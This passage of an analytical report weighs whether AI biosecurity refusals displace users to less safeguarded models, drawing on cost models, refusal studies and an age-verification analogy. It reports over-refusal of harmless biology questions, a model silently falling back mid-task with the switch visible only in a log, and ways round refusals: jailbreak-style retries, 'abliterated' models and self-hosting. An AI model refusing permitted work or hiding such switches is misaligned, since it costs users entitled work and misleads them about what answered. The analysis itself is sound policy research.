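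The open-weight models' lag made no difference for one real laboratory question. Bede.im's author and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, and why the method works best in salty conditions. Laboratories use it to clear away human DNA so they can sequence the microbes making someone ill. The two gave the question to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and to four leading open-weight models, all with tools for finding papers.

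Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and every other model answered. Quick gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 85%. Its answer took about three and a half minutes and cost five cents, about twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal. Kimi K3 at its highest setting also got 85%, but it took 27 minutes and cost 99 cents. Opus 5 got 75% and cost $2.15.

This test used one question and one judge, who had written the question himself, so a ten-point gap between reports could easily reverse on another topic. It also didn't make the harder comparison, between an open-weight model and Fable or Mythos on dual-use biology. The test does show that for some honest users the less safeguarded tool is cheaper and no worse.

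Hardware matters only to people who run a model on their own machine. The larger GPT-oss has 120 billion parameters and takes about 60 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, several times what an ordinary laptop has. At the same compression, the DeepSeek V3 models, with around 670 billion parameters, need more than 300 gigabytes. The smaller GPT-oss needs only about 10, so a student could run it at home, but it refused 37.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, more than most of the larger open-weight models.

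Most people who switch will therefore use a copy that a company hosts. The bede.im comparison used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and cost $4.59 in total.

Privacy also depends on whether the model runs on the user's own computer or on a host's. Questions to a local model stay on that computer, which suits a researcher with an unpublished sequence or a patient's data. Questions to a hosted model go to the host and sometimes to an intermediary, each with its own rules on how long it keeps them. If a scientist leaves Claude for another hosted model, a different company holds her records, possibly in a country whose laws protect her less. Malicious users have the same options, and running a model locally hides them best, though it costs the most in hardware.

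### Staying there and asking riskier questions

A student who leaves Claude for good and asks DeepSeek about mitochondria puts nobody in more danger, because the question is just as harmless in another app. Keeping such users makes people safer only if some of them later ask something dangerous that the first company would block or notice.

Switching to a less safeguarded tool could lead to harm in a few ways. A researcher who switched because of false refusals may get a flawed protocol for risky work from a model that gives no warning. An honest student who switched may turn malicious years later, though this must be very rare. A curious user may take one refused question to a permissive model, find that it answers anything, and keep asking, though the result is usually just a better-informed person. Nobody knows how often any of these happens, and the argument relies on them more than its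 supporters tend to admit.

It also isn't clear that users who switch to less safeguarded tools stay with them. One user, writing on bede.im, was using Claude and open-weight models side by side, and went back to Claude often enough to notice that its filters had loosened over time and then tightened again with Opus 5.5. Moving between chatbots takes seconds, so users can return as easily as they left. A student who left Fable in June over refused questions about mitochondria had good reason to try it again after the August rewrite.

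The permissive tool may not stay permissive either. Marshall and colleagues ran the same prompts on four leading models a second time on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. Someone who chose Gemini in May because it was less strict than GPT-5.5 would have found the order reversed by July.

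Downloaded models are the exception, because no company can strengthen the safeguards on a copy stored on someone's own computer. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. So this part of the argument is strongest for the small group of people with the hardware and skill to run a capable model themselves, and weak for the many who briefly switch to another app.

### Malicious users: how much of the protection is left

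Suppose malicious users would get a certain amount of help from a model if it refused nobody. Once it refuses them, a share d go to another tool, and that tool gives them a fraction k of the help they would have had. The refusal then fails to prevent d × k of the original harm, so

share of harm averted = 1 − d × k.

If half of the refused users switch to another tool (d = 0.5) and that tool is 60% as helpful (k = 0.6), the refusal still averts 70% of the harm. Nobody has measured d or k, so this example only illustrates how the two interact.

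| Share who switch (d) | Help from the other tool (k) | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The protection disappears only if both values are high. A determined group may well all switch, but if the other tool gives them only 30% of the help, refusing them still prevents most of the harm. As long as the other tool is no more helpful (k is no higher than 1), switching by malicious users can at most make a refusal useless, so a critic who claims that refusing them backfires has to show harm from another source.

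Defenders of strict safeguards reply that d is below 1 because some people with a harmful idea will give up when the first model refuses. This is plausible, but Marshall and colleagues' results suggest that a refusal is only a slight obstacle for anyone who tries a second model, since a single permissive model answered 95% of the dangerous prompts. Refusals also deter the less capable people. Anyone who gives up after one refusal was probably never going to manage months of laboratory work, while the trained scientists whom Anthropic cut off in September had gone to some trouble to keep using Claude.

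The better reply is that weaker tools help less. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is true, k is well below 1 for the most dangerous tasks, whatever it is for textbook questions. But this is Anthropic's own claim, and it would hold only until other models catch up. If open-weight models trail by four months, a capability that is unique in June may be widely available by the autumn. Developers keep releasing stronger models, so a new gap keeps opening, and strict safeguards delay access to each advance by about that long. A delay of a few months is useful if it gives governments time to prepare, but it is less than "prevents misuse" implies.

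The effect of a refusal also depends on how much the model would have helped. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices tried virology-related laboratory tasks with or without models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one. If the first model would have helped little, refusing prevents little, and it hardly matters which tool the person turns to next.

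The formula also assumes that the first company catches every malicious request. If it catches only a share c, the harm averted is c × (1 − d × k). The strictest combination that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. At that rate, the 70% in the first row becomes 43%. The 62% comes from older models and filters, and Fable's classifier may do better. Even so, hidden hazards probably weaken the case for strict filters at least as much as displacement does.

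### Honest users: a loss that switching reduces

Now take 10,000 false refusals. Suppose that 30% of the people refused switch to another tool and lose 4 minutes each, while the rest stay, reword their questions or look things up, and lose 10 minutes each. The total cost is

7,000 × 10 + 3,000 × 4 = 82,000 minutes, or about 1,370 hours.

If nobody could switch tools, honest users would lose 100,000 minutes to the 10,000 refusals. If everybody switched, they would lose 40,000. The more honest users the company drives away, the less time they lose, though they would lose none without the refusals.

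The advantage of switching depends on the other tool giving good answers. If one answer in ten is wrong and each mistake wastes an hour, switchers lose another 6 minutes per answer on average, which erases their advantage. Experts would catch most mistakes early, but beginners might well lose time by switching.

When a refused user moves to another tool, the first company can no longer see the conversation. Anthropic apparently found the scientists it cut off by looking at how they used their accounts, and it can't do that with people who have left. Suppose the company answered everyone but watched closely, and stopped a malicious user in time with probability v. Answering would then let through a share 1 − v of the harm, and refusing would let through d × k. If d × k is 0.3, refusing lets through less harm unless the company catches more than 70% of malicious users in time, which would be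 hard. If d × k is 0.81, as in the third row of the table, answering and watching lets through less harm if the company catches more than 19%.

So the point about lost visibility is strong exactly when the alternatives are nearly as good as the original tool. It also slightly understates what a company can learn from refusals, because the company sees the requests it blocks, and several blocked attempts in a row are a warning sign. But someone who leaves after the first refusal gives the company very little information.

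### Whether the loss outweighs the harm prevented

The two sides can be compared if the harm from malicious users is measured in hours, like the honest users' time. M is the harm, in hours of life lost, that malicious users would do with the first model's help if it refused nobody, over the period in which honest users meet those 10,000 false refusals.

If nobody switched, honest users would lose 1,667 hours and refusals would prevent all of M, so refusing would be worthwhile if M exceeded 1,667 hours. With the switching assumed above, honest users lose 1,367 hours and refusals prevent 70% of M, so M has to exceed 1,367 / 0.7, or about 1,950 hours, a threshold 17% higher. With d × k at 0.81, the threshold is about 7,200 hours, more than four times as high as with no switching.

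A person with forty years left to live has about 350,000 hours. On the first set of numbers, refusing is worthwhile if the refused requests together carry more than about a 0.6% chance of one death. On the pessimistic numbers, the threshold is about 2%. Ten million false refusals would multiply both thresholds by a thousand, to five or six expected deaths on the first set of numbers and about twenty on the pessimistic ones. These thresholds are low compared with the expected deaths from even an unlikely pandemic.

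The argument therefore fails for requests that carry a real chance of catastrophe, unless the other tools are almost as good and almost all malicious people use them. It succeeds for questions about mitochondria but isn't needed there, because refusing them prevents no harm, so any burden on honest users is too much whether or not they switch. Displacement can change the decision only for dual-use work where M is modest and open-weight models are already strong. The saponin question, whose answer helps laboratories diagnose infections, looks like a good example.

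Anthropic mainly tries to keep honest users from leaving by falling back to a weaker model, which gives them a response immediately and keeps the conversation where the company can see it. This works when the weaker model is good enough and the software actually uses it. Anthropic says that users who have turned off automatic switching can still send a blocked question to a weaker model manually. Fallback is harder to do well on long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so a researcher reading the answer would not know she had a reason to leave.

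## How often refused users switch tools

Nobody has published a figure for how many people take a science question to another AI tool after a refusal, so the size of this displacement has to be guessed from indirect evidence. The best measurement of displacement comes from a study of pornography sites. Some people have described leaving an AI tool after a refusal, but nobody has counted those who stayed. Experiments and chat logs record how people react to a refusal but not where they go next, and download counts don't show why people chose a tool.

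### Threats to leave

Complaints about refusals often fail to distinguish between threatening to leave, cancelling a subscription and actually switching tools. Threats are the most common of the three and the weakest evidence of switching. A laboratory worker made one in *Terms of use and Usage policies for scientific protocols*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's user forum. The worker had listed the laboratory's DNA sequencing equipment and asked ChatGPT for the best protocol for a sample. ChatGPT withheld the answer "for safety reasons", and did so again when the worker shortened the question. The worker was trying rival chatbots, all of which reportedly gave step-by-step laboratory instructions, and warned that without a fix "I and many friends in wet-labs are out".

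The worker seems to have kept their subscription for about a year after first threatening to cancel, though they may have used a rival for protocols in the meantime. In August 2026 someone started the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* and said they had reported the same problem, over the same phrase about "actionable steps", about a year earlier. This is probably the same person. They had been paying OpenAI for about three years and were now "seriously considering cancelling".

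Other people in the 2025 thread got around the block without leaving OpenAI. One switched from the "thinking" model back to the standard one, and the laboratory worker kept using GPT-4 in an old version of the Mac app. An older model with fewer blocks can itself be a less safeguarded tool, so refusals may push some users to less safeguarded tools without OpenAI losing them as customers.

In the 2026 thread, the virologist in Taiwan with only a personal account wrote that OpenAI's policy "forces me to switch to other AI services", but didn't name one or say they had already switched. A diabetes researcher complained that OpenAI's Astra model paused for an extra check on every turn and sometimes censored harmless requests, and planned to go back to Claude. Claude was among the stricter models in *RefusalBench*, so this switch would not leave the researcher with weaker safeguards.

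Nobody in either thread reports having cancelled a subscription. Cancellation counts can miss switching in laboratories like the immunology PhD student's, where people use Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT side by side and can take a refused question to another model without cancelling anything. Subscribers may also cancel for reasons other than refusals, such as the change in July that made Pro subscribers pay extra for Fable.

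Derya Unutmaz, the immunologist whom Fable had blocked on "hello" in June, went back to the model the day it returned. In a July post that NDTV Profit reproduced, he said he would not waste any more time with it. The post doesn't mention another tool, and he could have kept using Opus in the same app.

### Reported switches

Reports of actual switches are rarer. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Shuts Down Protein Design Project, Driving Researcher to Open-Weight Models*, a researcher wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had shut down a client's protein design project over its platform policies, and that the researcher had moved to open-weight models as a result. The article is an unsigned summary that gives no name, date, prompts or details of the protein. It treats the project as harmless without evidence. "Shut down" may also mean that OpenAI closed the account, in which case the researcher could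 not have stayed, unlike someone whose question was refused.

The scientist who took a Lassa vaccine design to DeepSeek gave a first-hand account that nobody has verified. The researcher behind the bede.im comparison started using open-weight models but kept using Claude.

The best-documented switch happened in cybersecurity. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns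 to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the switch drew more attention than the break-in.

In this case the refusal clearly came first, and the same task then went straight to a model outside any provider's control. Refusals may not have been the only reason for the switch. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which Hugging Face named as a second benefit. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, so it probably expects to use one again. It also insisted that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

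Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it has the hardware and staff to run a large model, and its business depends on people using open-weight models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes a wider problem, with the companies' limits hindering both network defenders and researchers who look for flaws by attacking systems. That is evidence of frustration in the field, but it doesn't show how many people moved to GLM or another tool.

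Cases like these show that refusals sometimes lead people to less safeguarded tools. We can't calculate how often from them, because nobody knows how many refused people did something else. Ten such cases would mean a displacement rate of 50% if 20 people had been refused, and 0.1% if 10,000 had.

### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied what people say about chatbot refusals. They recruited 480 people online and showed each of them eight requests to a chatbot, with prepared responses that ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Each request came with an invented motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be told that they were collecting them for a coffee-table book, or that they wanted to twist them into something offensive. Participants rated each response on several scales, including how willing they would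 be to use the chatbot again.

The ratings depended heavily on the kind of response and hardly at all on the motive. People liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Among the refusals, they were least bothered by what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a general answer that omits the actionable details and contains no explicit refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

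The result suggests that the form of a refusal affects whether people want to leave. Fable's fallback to Opus therefore seems sensible, since an answer from Opus is closer to a full answer than any lesser response tested in the experiment. But the participants were paid, had assigned motives, and only rated their willingness to use a chatbot again. Their ratings are about as indirect as evidence of switching as the threats on OpenAI's forum, though they cover a balanced sample of situations and not only people angry enough to post.

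Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. For *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled responses and used it to find refusals in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and 4% when the other model had answered normally. Refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking access to current data, won 16%. Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

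When Arena voters see an answer beside a refusal, they unsurprisingly prefer the answer. A biology student using Claude sees only the refusal, and to get an answer she has to think of another tool, open it and ask again. The votes therefore measure how much people would like a less restrictive model, not how many switch to one.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate a model of the market. They found that commercial models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. In their model, imposing the same moderation on every developer could increase the commercial models' dominance. The study supports the idea that strict safeguards help permissive models compete, but it can't establish how many real customers switch to them, because the market is simulated and choosing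 a model takes one click and no subscription.

### What people type next

The closest thing to a causal estimate comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who studied what people did after a refusal in two large public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. People who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does, so simply comparing refused and answered users would be misleading. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the randomness in language models' output, which means the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer the same question. For example, two people sent the open-weight model Vicuna an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The person Vicuna refused left, and the person it answered continued the conversation.

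Kireyev matched near-identical prompts in this way, adjusted statistically for their content, and measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Of 19 combinations of model and log, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal clearly reduced the chance of another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect could have been zero.

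| Model and users | Change in chance of another message | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 points | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 points | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | −7.6 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o, sample with extra risky prompts | −2.9 points | Yes |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 points | No |
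| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 points | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sample with extra risky prompts | +8.2 points | No |

The adjustment mattered a lot for some models. Without it, Koala's refusals would appear to cause a drop of 21 points instead of 3. Anyone who estimates the effect of Fable's blocks by comparing blocked users with everyone else could make the same mistake.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's positive figure is uncertain, but Kireyev traced it to a group of persistent users. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated the refused request or pushed it further, and 17.3% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Of all the follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which make the model try again. These users stayed and argued with the model. Many probably had worse intentions than a biology student, but Anthropic's help page advises honest users to reword and retry too.

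These figures measure the net change in the number of people who send another message, so more than 17% of refused users could be switching tools. Suppose that out of 100 refused users, 20 leave for another chatbot, while 15 who would otherwise have finished stay to retry. The measured drop is 5 points, although 20 people switched. The figures can also overstate switching, because someone who closes the window may have given up, gone to bed or started a new conversation with the same model. Kireyev presents the figures as a measure of drop-off within a conversation, not of lost customers.

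The logs are also weak evidence about science questions. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above a low threshold for risk, and a question about mitochondria would score close to zero. The people in the logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research platforms, writing in English. GPT-4o's two figures come from the same platform but differ by a factor of more than two, so the effect depends heavily on who is asking, and the 7.6-point figure can't be assumed to hold for medical students.

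Kireyev also cites an older study of a bank's chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. That percentage is a share of the people who left, so it doesn't show what share of the people who met a failure went on to leave. The argument that refusals push users to other tools depends on that second share.

### Downloads and usage shares

Unlike chat logs, download counts show which tools people turn to, but not whether a model refused them first. Many people alter open-weight models to refuse less and publish them on sites such as Hugging Face, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a nickname for removing the part of the model's internal activity that leads it to refuse). These sites display each model's download count.

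A rising download count would be consistent with displacement, but people download these models for sexual role-play, fiction, security testing, research on safeguards and curiosity. Downloads also don't match the number of users. A server that fetches a model every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads a month, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Even an exact count of users wouldn't show whether a commercial model had refused them first, or whether the question was about biology.

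Usage shares on marketplaces such as OpenRouter are better than download counts in one respect, because they measure how much people use a model. But marketplaces usually count tokens, not people. A student's question and answer might come to 1,200 tokens, while a programming agent that works overnight could use 12 million, as much as 10,000 such exchanges. If every biology student on a marketplace moved to DeepSeek, a few programmers' usage could hide the change. Price could also explain any shift. In the saponin test, DeepSeek's answer cost a small fraction of what Opus 5's did, which is reason enough to switch even without a refusal.

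No company or marketplace seems to have published Fable usage figures that separate biology from other subjects for the periods around the June launch or the August rewrite. Fable's total usage would be hard to interpret, because the shutdown, the new charge for Pro subscribers and the change of fallback model all came between the launch and the rewrite. A drop in late July might be due to refusals, but the new charge is at least as likely a cause.

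### Age checks on pornography sites

Researchers have properly measured this kind of switching among users of pornography sites, after American states began requiring the sites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and many other states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors entirely in nearly all the other states with such laws. Its competitor XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. So the largest site became harder to use or unavailable, while a similar one remained open without age checks.

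Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state over time. For each state with an age-verification law, they estimated what searches would have looked like without it, using states that had no such law and the trends before it took effect. The difference between this estimate and the actual searches is their estimate of the law's effect. They registered their predictions and method in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main figures.

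| Search term | Change over the three months after a law took effect |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN (software that can hide a user's location) | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

They then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices of dates, data and statistical methods, producing 3,200 estimates in all. Pornhub searches fell in 98% of the relevant estimates and XVideos searches rose in 98.6%. The rise in VPN searches was less robust, appearing in about 81%.

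Most of the searches that Pornhub lost did not reappear at XVideos. Pornhub's percentage fall and XVideos's percentage rise were almost equal, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. A state with 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the law would have 147 and 148 afterwards. XVideos would gain 48 searches, or about 31% of the 153 that Pornhub lost. Lang and colleagues similarly estimate that the net fall was about two-thirds of the fall at Pornhub.

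The 31% figure probably underestimates displacement. The two sites made up only about 40% of the market, so some of the other 69% must have gone to smaller sites, and some used a VPN to reach Pornhub as if from another state. However, Google Trends counts searches, not visits. Lang and colleagues found strong correlations (0.84 and 0.81) between its data and traffic estimates for the two sites, but the data leave out people who type an address directly. Some compliant companies reported losing 80% or more of their traffic.

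XVideos gained new visitors while total searches fell, so critics of strict safeguards could fairly cite the first change and defenders the second. I know of no reason to expect AI refusals to produce only one of these effects.

 The size of each effect is another matter, because science questions differ from pornography in several ways.

When Pornhub withdrew from most of these states, its users there lost access to the site, while a question blocked in the Claude apps usually gets an answer from Opus. Where Pornhub stayed open, visitors had to prove their age, which many adults would rather not do for a pornography site. Users don't have to do this before asking Fable a question about cells. Science questions also have substitutes outside AI, such as textbooks and colleagues. These differences suggest that refusals displace a smaller share of people than the age laws did.

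Other differences point toward more switching. Many people already have two or three chatbots open, so they can move a question in seconds. A biologist who uses AI all day may also get dozens of refusals a week, which is a stronger reason to switch than a single announcement.

The laws in the age study were meant to protect minors, but Google Trends doesn't record ages, so Lang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people who switched were teenagers or adults. Usage totals for chatbots would likewise not separate malicious users from those who were only annoyed by a refusal.

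The study also doesn't settle whether people keep using the alternatives. The increase in XVideos searches held up fairly well over three months, but interest in VPNs faded. By Lang and colleagues' measure, searches for VPNs gained 95 points in the first month and only 78 in the next two combined. They also mention that more than three million TikTok users briefly moved to apps such as Xiaohongshu within two days in early 2025, when TikTok's future in the United States was in doubt.

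### A study that would answer the question

The key figure is the share of people who move to a less safeguarded tool because of a false refusal. The denominator is everyone who had at least one false refusal on a science question during a set period, including those who gave up and those who were happy with the fallback, not just those who complained or cancelled. The numerator is the number of them who used a less safeguarded tool for science within, say, a week of the refusal, minus the number who would have done so anyway. Counting every refused person who also uses DeepSeek would wrongly include people who would have used it anyway.

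Anthropic could identify the false refusals with fairly little effort. If it still has the questions that Fable blocked in July, it could run them through the August classifier. Any question the new classifier allows was a false refusal by the company's own later standard. The new classifier still blocks harmless virology questions, so outside experts would have to judge a sample of the blocked virology questions.

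Kireyev's method wouldn't work well for Fable because it needs a model that refuses a question on one occasion and answers it on another, and Fable's filter at launch blocked almost all biology. Llama 2, one of the models in Kireyev's collection, refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were already too predictable for the method. Fable did treat identical questions from some users differently, because its classifier also reads files and memory. But the users with the most biology in their memory are mostly biologists, who may be more likely to switch tools for other reasons.

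People who asked Fable about mathematics would make a better comparison group. The filter blocked none of the mathematics questions in the anonymous June test, but mathematics users went through the same launch, shutdown and price changes. The study could follow both groups from May, before Fable existed, and see whether biology users changed their habits more. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

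| Share using a less safeguarded tool for their subject in a given week | Biology users | Mathematics users |
|---|---|---|
| May, before Fable | 5% | 6% |
| July, with the broad filter | 9% | 7% |
| Late August, after the rewrite | 7% | 8% |

In July the share rose by 4 points among biology users and by 1 point among mathematics users, so the filter displaced about 3% of biology users. Someone who looked only at biology users in July would have reported 9%. By late August both groups were 2 points above where they started, which would mean that the displaced users had come back. If the 3-point gap had remained, the effect would have outlasted the filter.

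The five weeks from 1 July to the rewrite are a better test than the June launch, when Fable was available for only three days before the shutdown. In those three days, the study could detect people who switched at once but not those who would have given up after a week. From 12 June, mathematics users had lost Fable too. From 20 July, the study would ideally include only Max subscribers, because Pro subscribers then had a financial reason to leave.

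August allows a second comparison because the new filter was due in Anthropic's own apps before it was due on other companies' clouds. For a while, the same biology question could be answered in the apps but refused on the clouds. If refusals drive people away, biology users should have started returning to the apps but not to the clouds. Cloud customers are mostly companies, so the two groups would need to be matched by type of work.

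Data on switching is hard to get. Anthropic has records of its refusals but can't see where people go afterwards, while DeepSeek can see what its users ask but not whether another tool refused them first. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have software record which AI tools they open and what they ask. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%, a study would need about 1,200 people in each group. If only one in twenty Fable users asked about biology, that would mean recruiting 24,000 Fable users at random, so recruiting through biology departments would be more practical. People running models on their own computers would have to report their use themselves.

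The researchers would also have to decide in advance which tools count as less safeguarded, and retest them during the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on BioTIER's dangerous prompts within weeks, so a move to Gemini could count as displacement in May but not in July. The researchers would also need to follow people for several months to see whether anyone's questions became riskier.

Malicious people won't volunteer for such a study, so it would measure only how often honest users switch tools. The closest thing to data on malicious users would be companies sharing information about accounts they have banned.

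OpenRouter could begin measuring this without recruiting anyone, because its system handles both requests when Claude refuses a customer's question and the same customer sends it to DeepSeek a minute later. It would have to separate people who chose to switch from software that developers had programmed to retry refused requests elsewhere. Its customers are mostly developers, not students, but its records could give a first estimate of how often a refused biology question goes to a more permissive model.

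## Who should bear the cost and which policies shift it

Even perfect data on switching would not settle who should lose time so that a company can block a dangerous request. Anthropic decided that biology users should, at least for a while, and many of them thought this was unfair. Both sides have decent arguments, and some policies would reduce the lost time enough to make the dispute matter less.

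### Why the cost might be worth accepting

A pandemic could kill millions of people, while a student who has to look up mitochondria in a textbook loses a few minutes. This gap may widen over time, so a filter that is hard to justify this year could be easier to justify next year. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reports that refusals have pushed some newer models' scores on risky biology tasks below those of older models in the same family. Overall scores still keep rising, even when every refusal counts as a failure.

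Anthropic also argues that holding Fable back until the filter improved would have been worse, because it would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The dates are roughly consistent with this, since the narrower classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch. Because Anthropic didn't wait, a biology student used Opus for biology and Fable for everything else when it was online, rather than Opus for everything until August. Her biology answers came from Opus either way, but with the early launch she lost time to blocks, lost any money she paid for them, and perhaps mistakenly believed that the best model was answering her.

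This defence of the launch is fairly convincing for anyone whose app had a fallback, but less convincing on who should pay. Anthropic wrote that blocking almost all biology let it offer the model to "users in other domains". Programmers got about forty days with a better model and Anthropic earned money from them, while biology users got notices that their questions were blocked. The company could have shared some of the gain by not charging for blocked biology questions, but by September it was charging for them.

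### Why the cost might be unfair

Anthropic's employees decide what its models refuse, and the users who lose time to those refusals have no part in the decision. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in a September interview carried by Business Standard that the company is "always balancing" faster medicine against risk. When Anthropic announced the August rewrite, it invited feedback but described no way for a user to get a particular block overturned.

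Users also depend on decisions that Anthropic doesn't control. The export-control order that took Fable offline in June covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A scientist who moved her analysis to Fable on 9 June lost access to the model on 12 June because of a dispute about software flaws. Laboratories that rely more heavily on one company's model lose more when the rules change.

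Refusals were a problem for heavy users before Fable. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle complained of daily frustration in May 2026, when Anthropic still blocked only a narrow set of biology questions. He isn't neutral, since he helped build the benchmark that LatchBio introduced with his complaint, but the benchmark is better evidence than the complaint. Its tasks are graded by biosafety level, a four-step scale of how much containment a laboratory needs. The gap between refusals of routine work and refusals of hidden hazards grew between levels 1 and 3. So honest scientists who study more dangerous organisms, some of whom are working on vaccines, seem to be affected most.

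The anonymous biologist whose guest essay Cremieux published in June thinks the danger is unproven. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict one has to show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States, yet misuse of medicines is not a major cause of death there. The biologist also suspects survivorship bias. People justify new rules by pointing to aviation or drug regulation because those rules lasted, and forget that the United States once listed cryptography as a munition.

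The comparison with medicines is weak, because someone who misuses a drug mostly harms themselves, while a pathogen spreads. Defenders of the filters can also reply that the victims of a pandemic wouldn't have consented either, and that there would be far more of them. The biologist's demand for "actual empirical data" is hard to meet because the most informative data would come from an attack.

Critics can reply that if imagining a catastrophe were enough to justify a filter, every subject would be filtered, because anyone can imagine one that starts with a chemistry question or a piece of software. A developer that wants to block millions of harmless questions should therefore publish evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic has mostly offered its own assessments, including the exercise in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

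The biologist argues that more intelligence can't speed up biology much, because researchers have to learn from slow experiments on living things. If so, Fable adds little to what an attacker could do, but it also adds little to honest research, and refusals hold researchers back less than they claim. Elsewhere in the essay, the biologist calls AI in the laboratory sciences "potentially a major accelerant" for new treatments. Refusals would then do more to hold back research, but the danger would also be more believable. The benefit and the danger needn't be equal, since a treatment has to be safe for patients and a weapon doesn't, but that difference seems to favour caution.

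### One attacker and 100,000 pupils

Suppose a rule blocks one would-be attacker and 100,000 pupils, each of whom loses five minutes. Together the pupils lose about 8,300 hours, or about 2.4% of the forty years a middle-aged person might have left. If only totals matter, the rule is worth having when it prevents more than 0.024 expected deaths. If the attack would kill a million people, the rule meets that threshold when the attacker's chance of success is above about 1 in 42 million.

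Some moral philosophers reject sums like this. They hold that tiny losses to separate people never add up to something worse than a death, because nobody suffers the total. On that view the rule is easier to justify, since no pupil loses more than five minutes. But the view is hard to apply when a death is only possible. People drive to the shops to save five minutes, and few think this is wrong, even though it carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

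A better reason to side with the pupils is that most of the benefit goes to other people. An attack that killed a million would kill about one person in 8,000. For a pupil with 65 years ahead of her, five minutes is about a seven-millionth of her remaining life. If she cared only about her own survival, she should accept the rule only if the attacker had a better than 1 in 850 chance of success. Between 1 in 850 and 1 in 42 million, the rule is good for the world but leaves the pupils worse off. This is a reason to compensate them or spread the burden, but a poor reason to scrap the rule.

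The case for the rule also depends on whether people can find the answer elsewhere. Suppose a pupil with a good textbook loses one minute instead of five, and an attacker who switches tools still gets nine tenths of the help, so the rule prevents only a tenth of the harm. The table shows how many deaths we would have to expect the attacker to cause with the model's help for the rule to do more good than harm.

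| | Attacker has no other tool | Attacker gets 90% of the help elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils lose five minutes each | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| Pupils lose one minute each | 0.005 | 0.05 |

All four numbers are small compared with the harm from a pandemic. But if the attacker could get all the help elsewhere, the rule would protect nobody and would not justify taking up any pupil's time.

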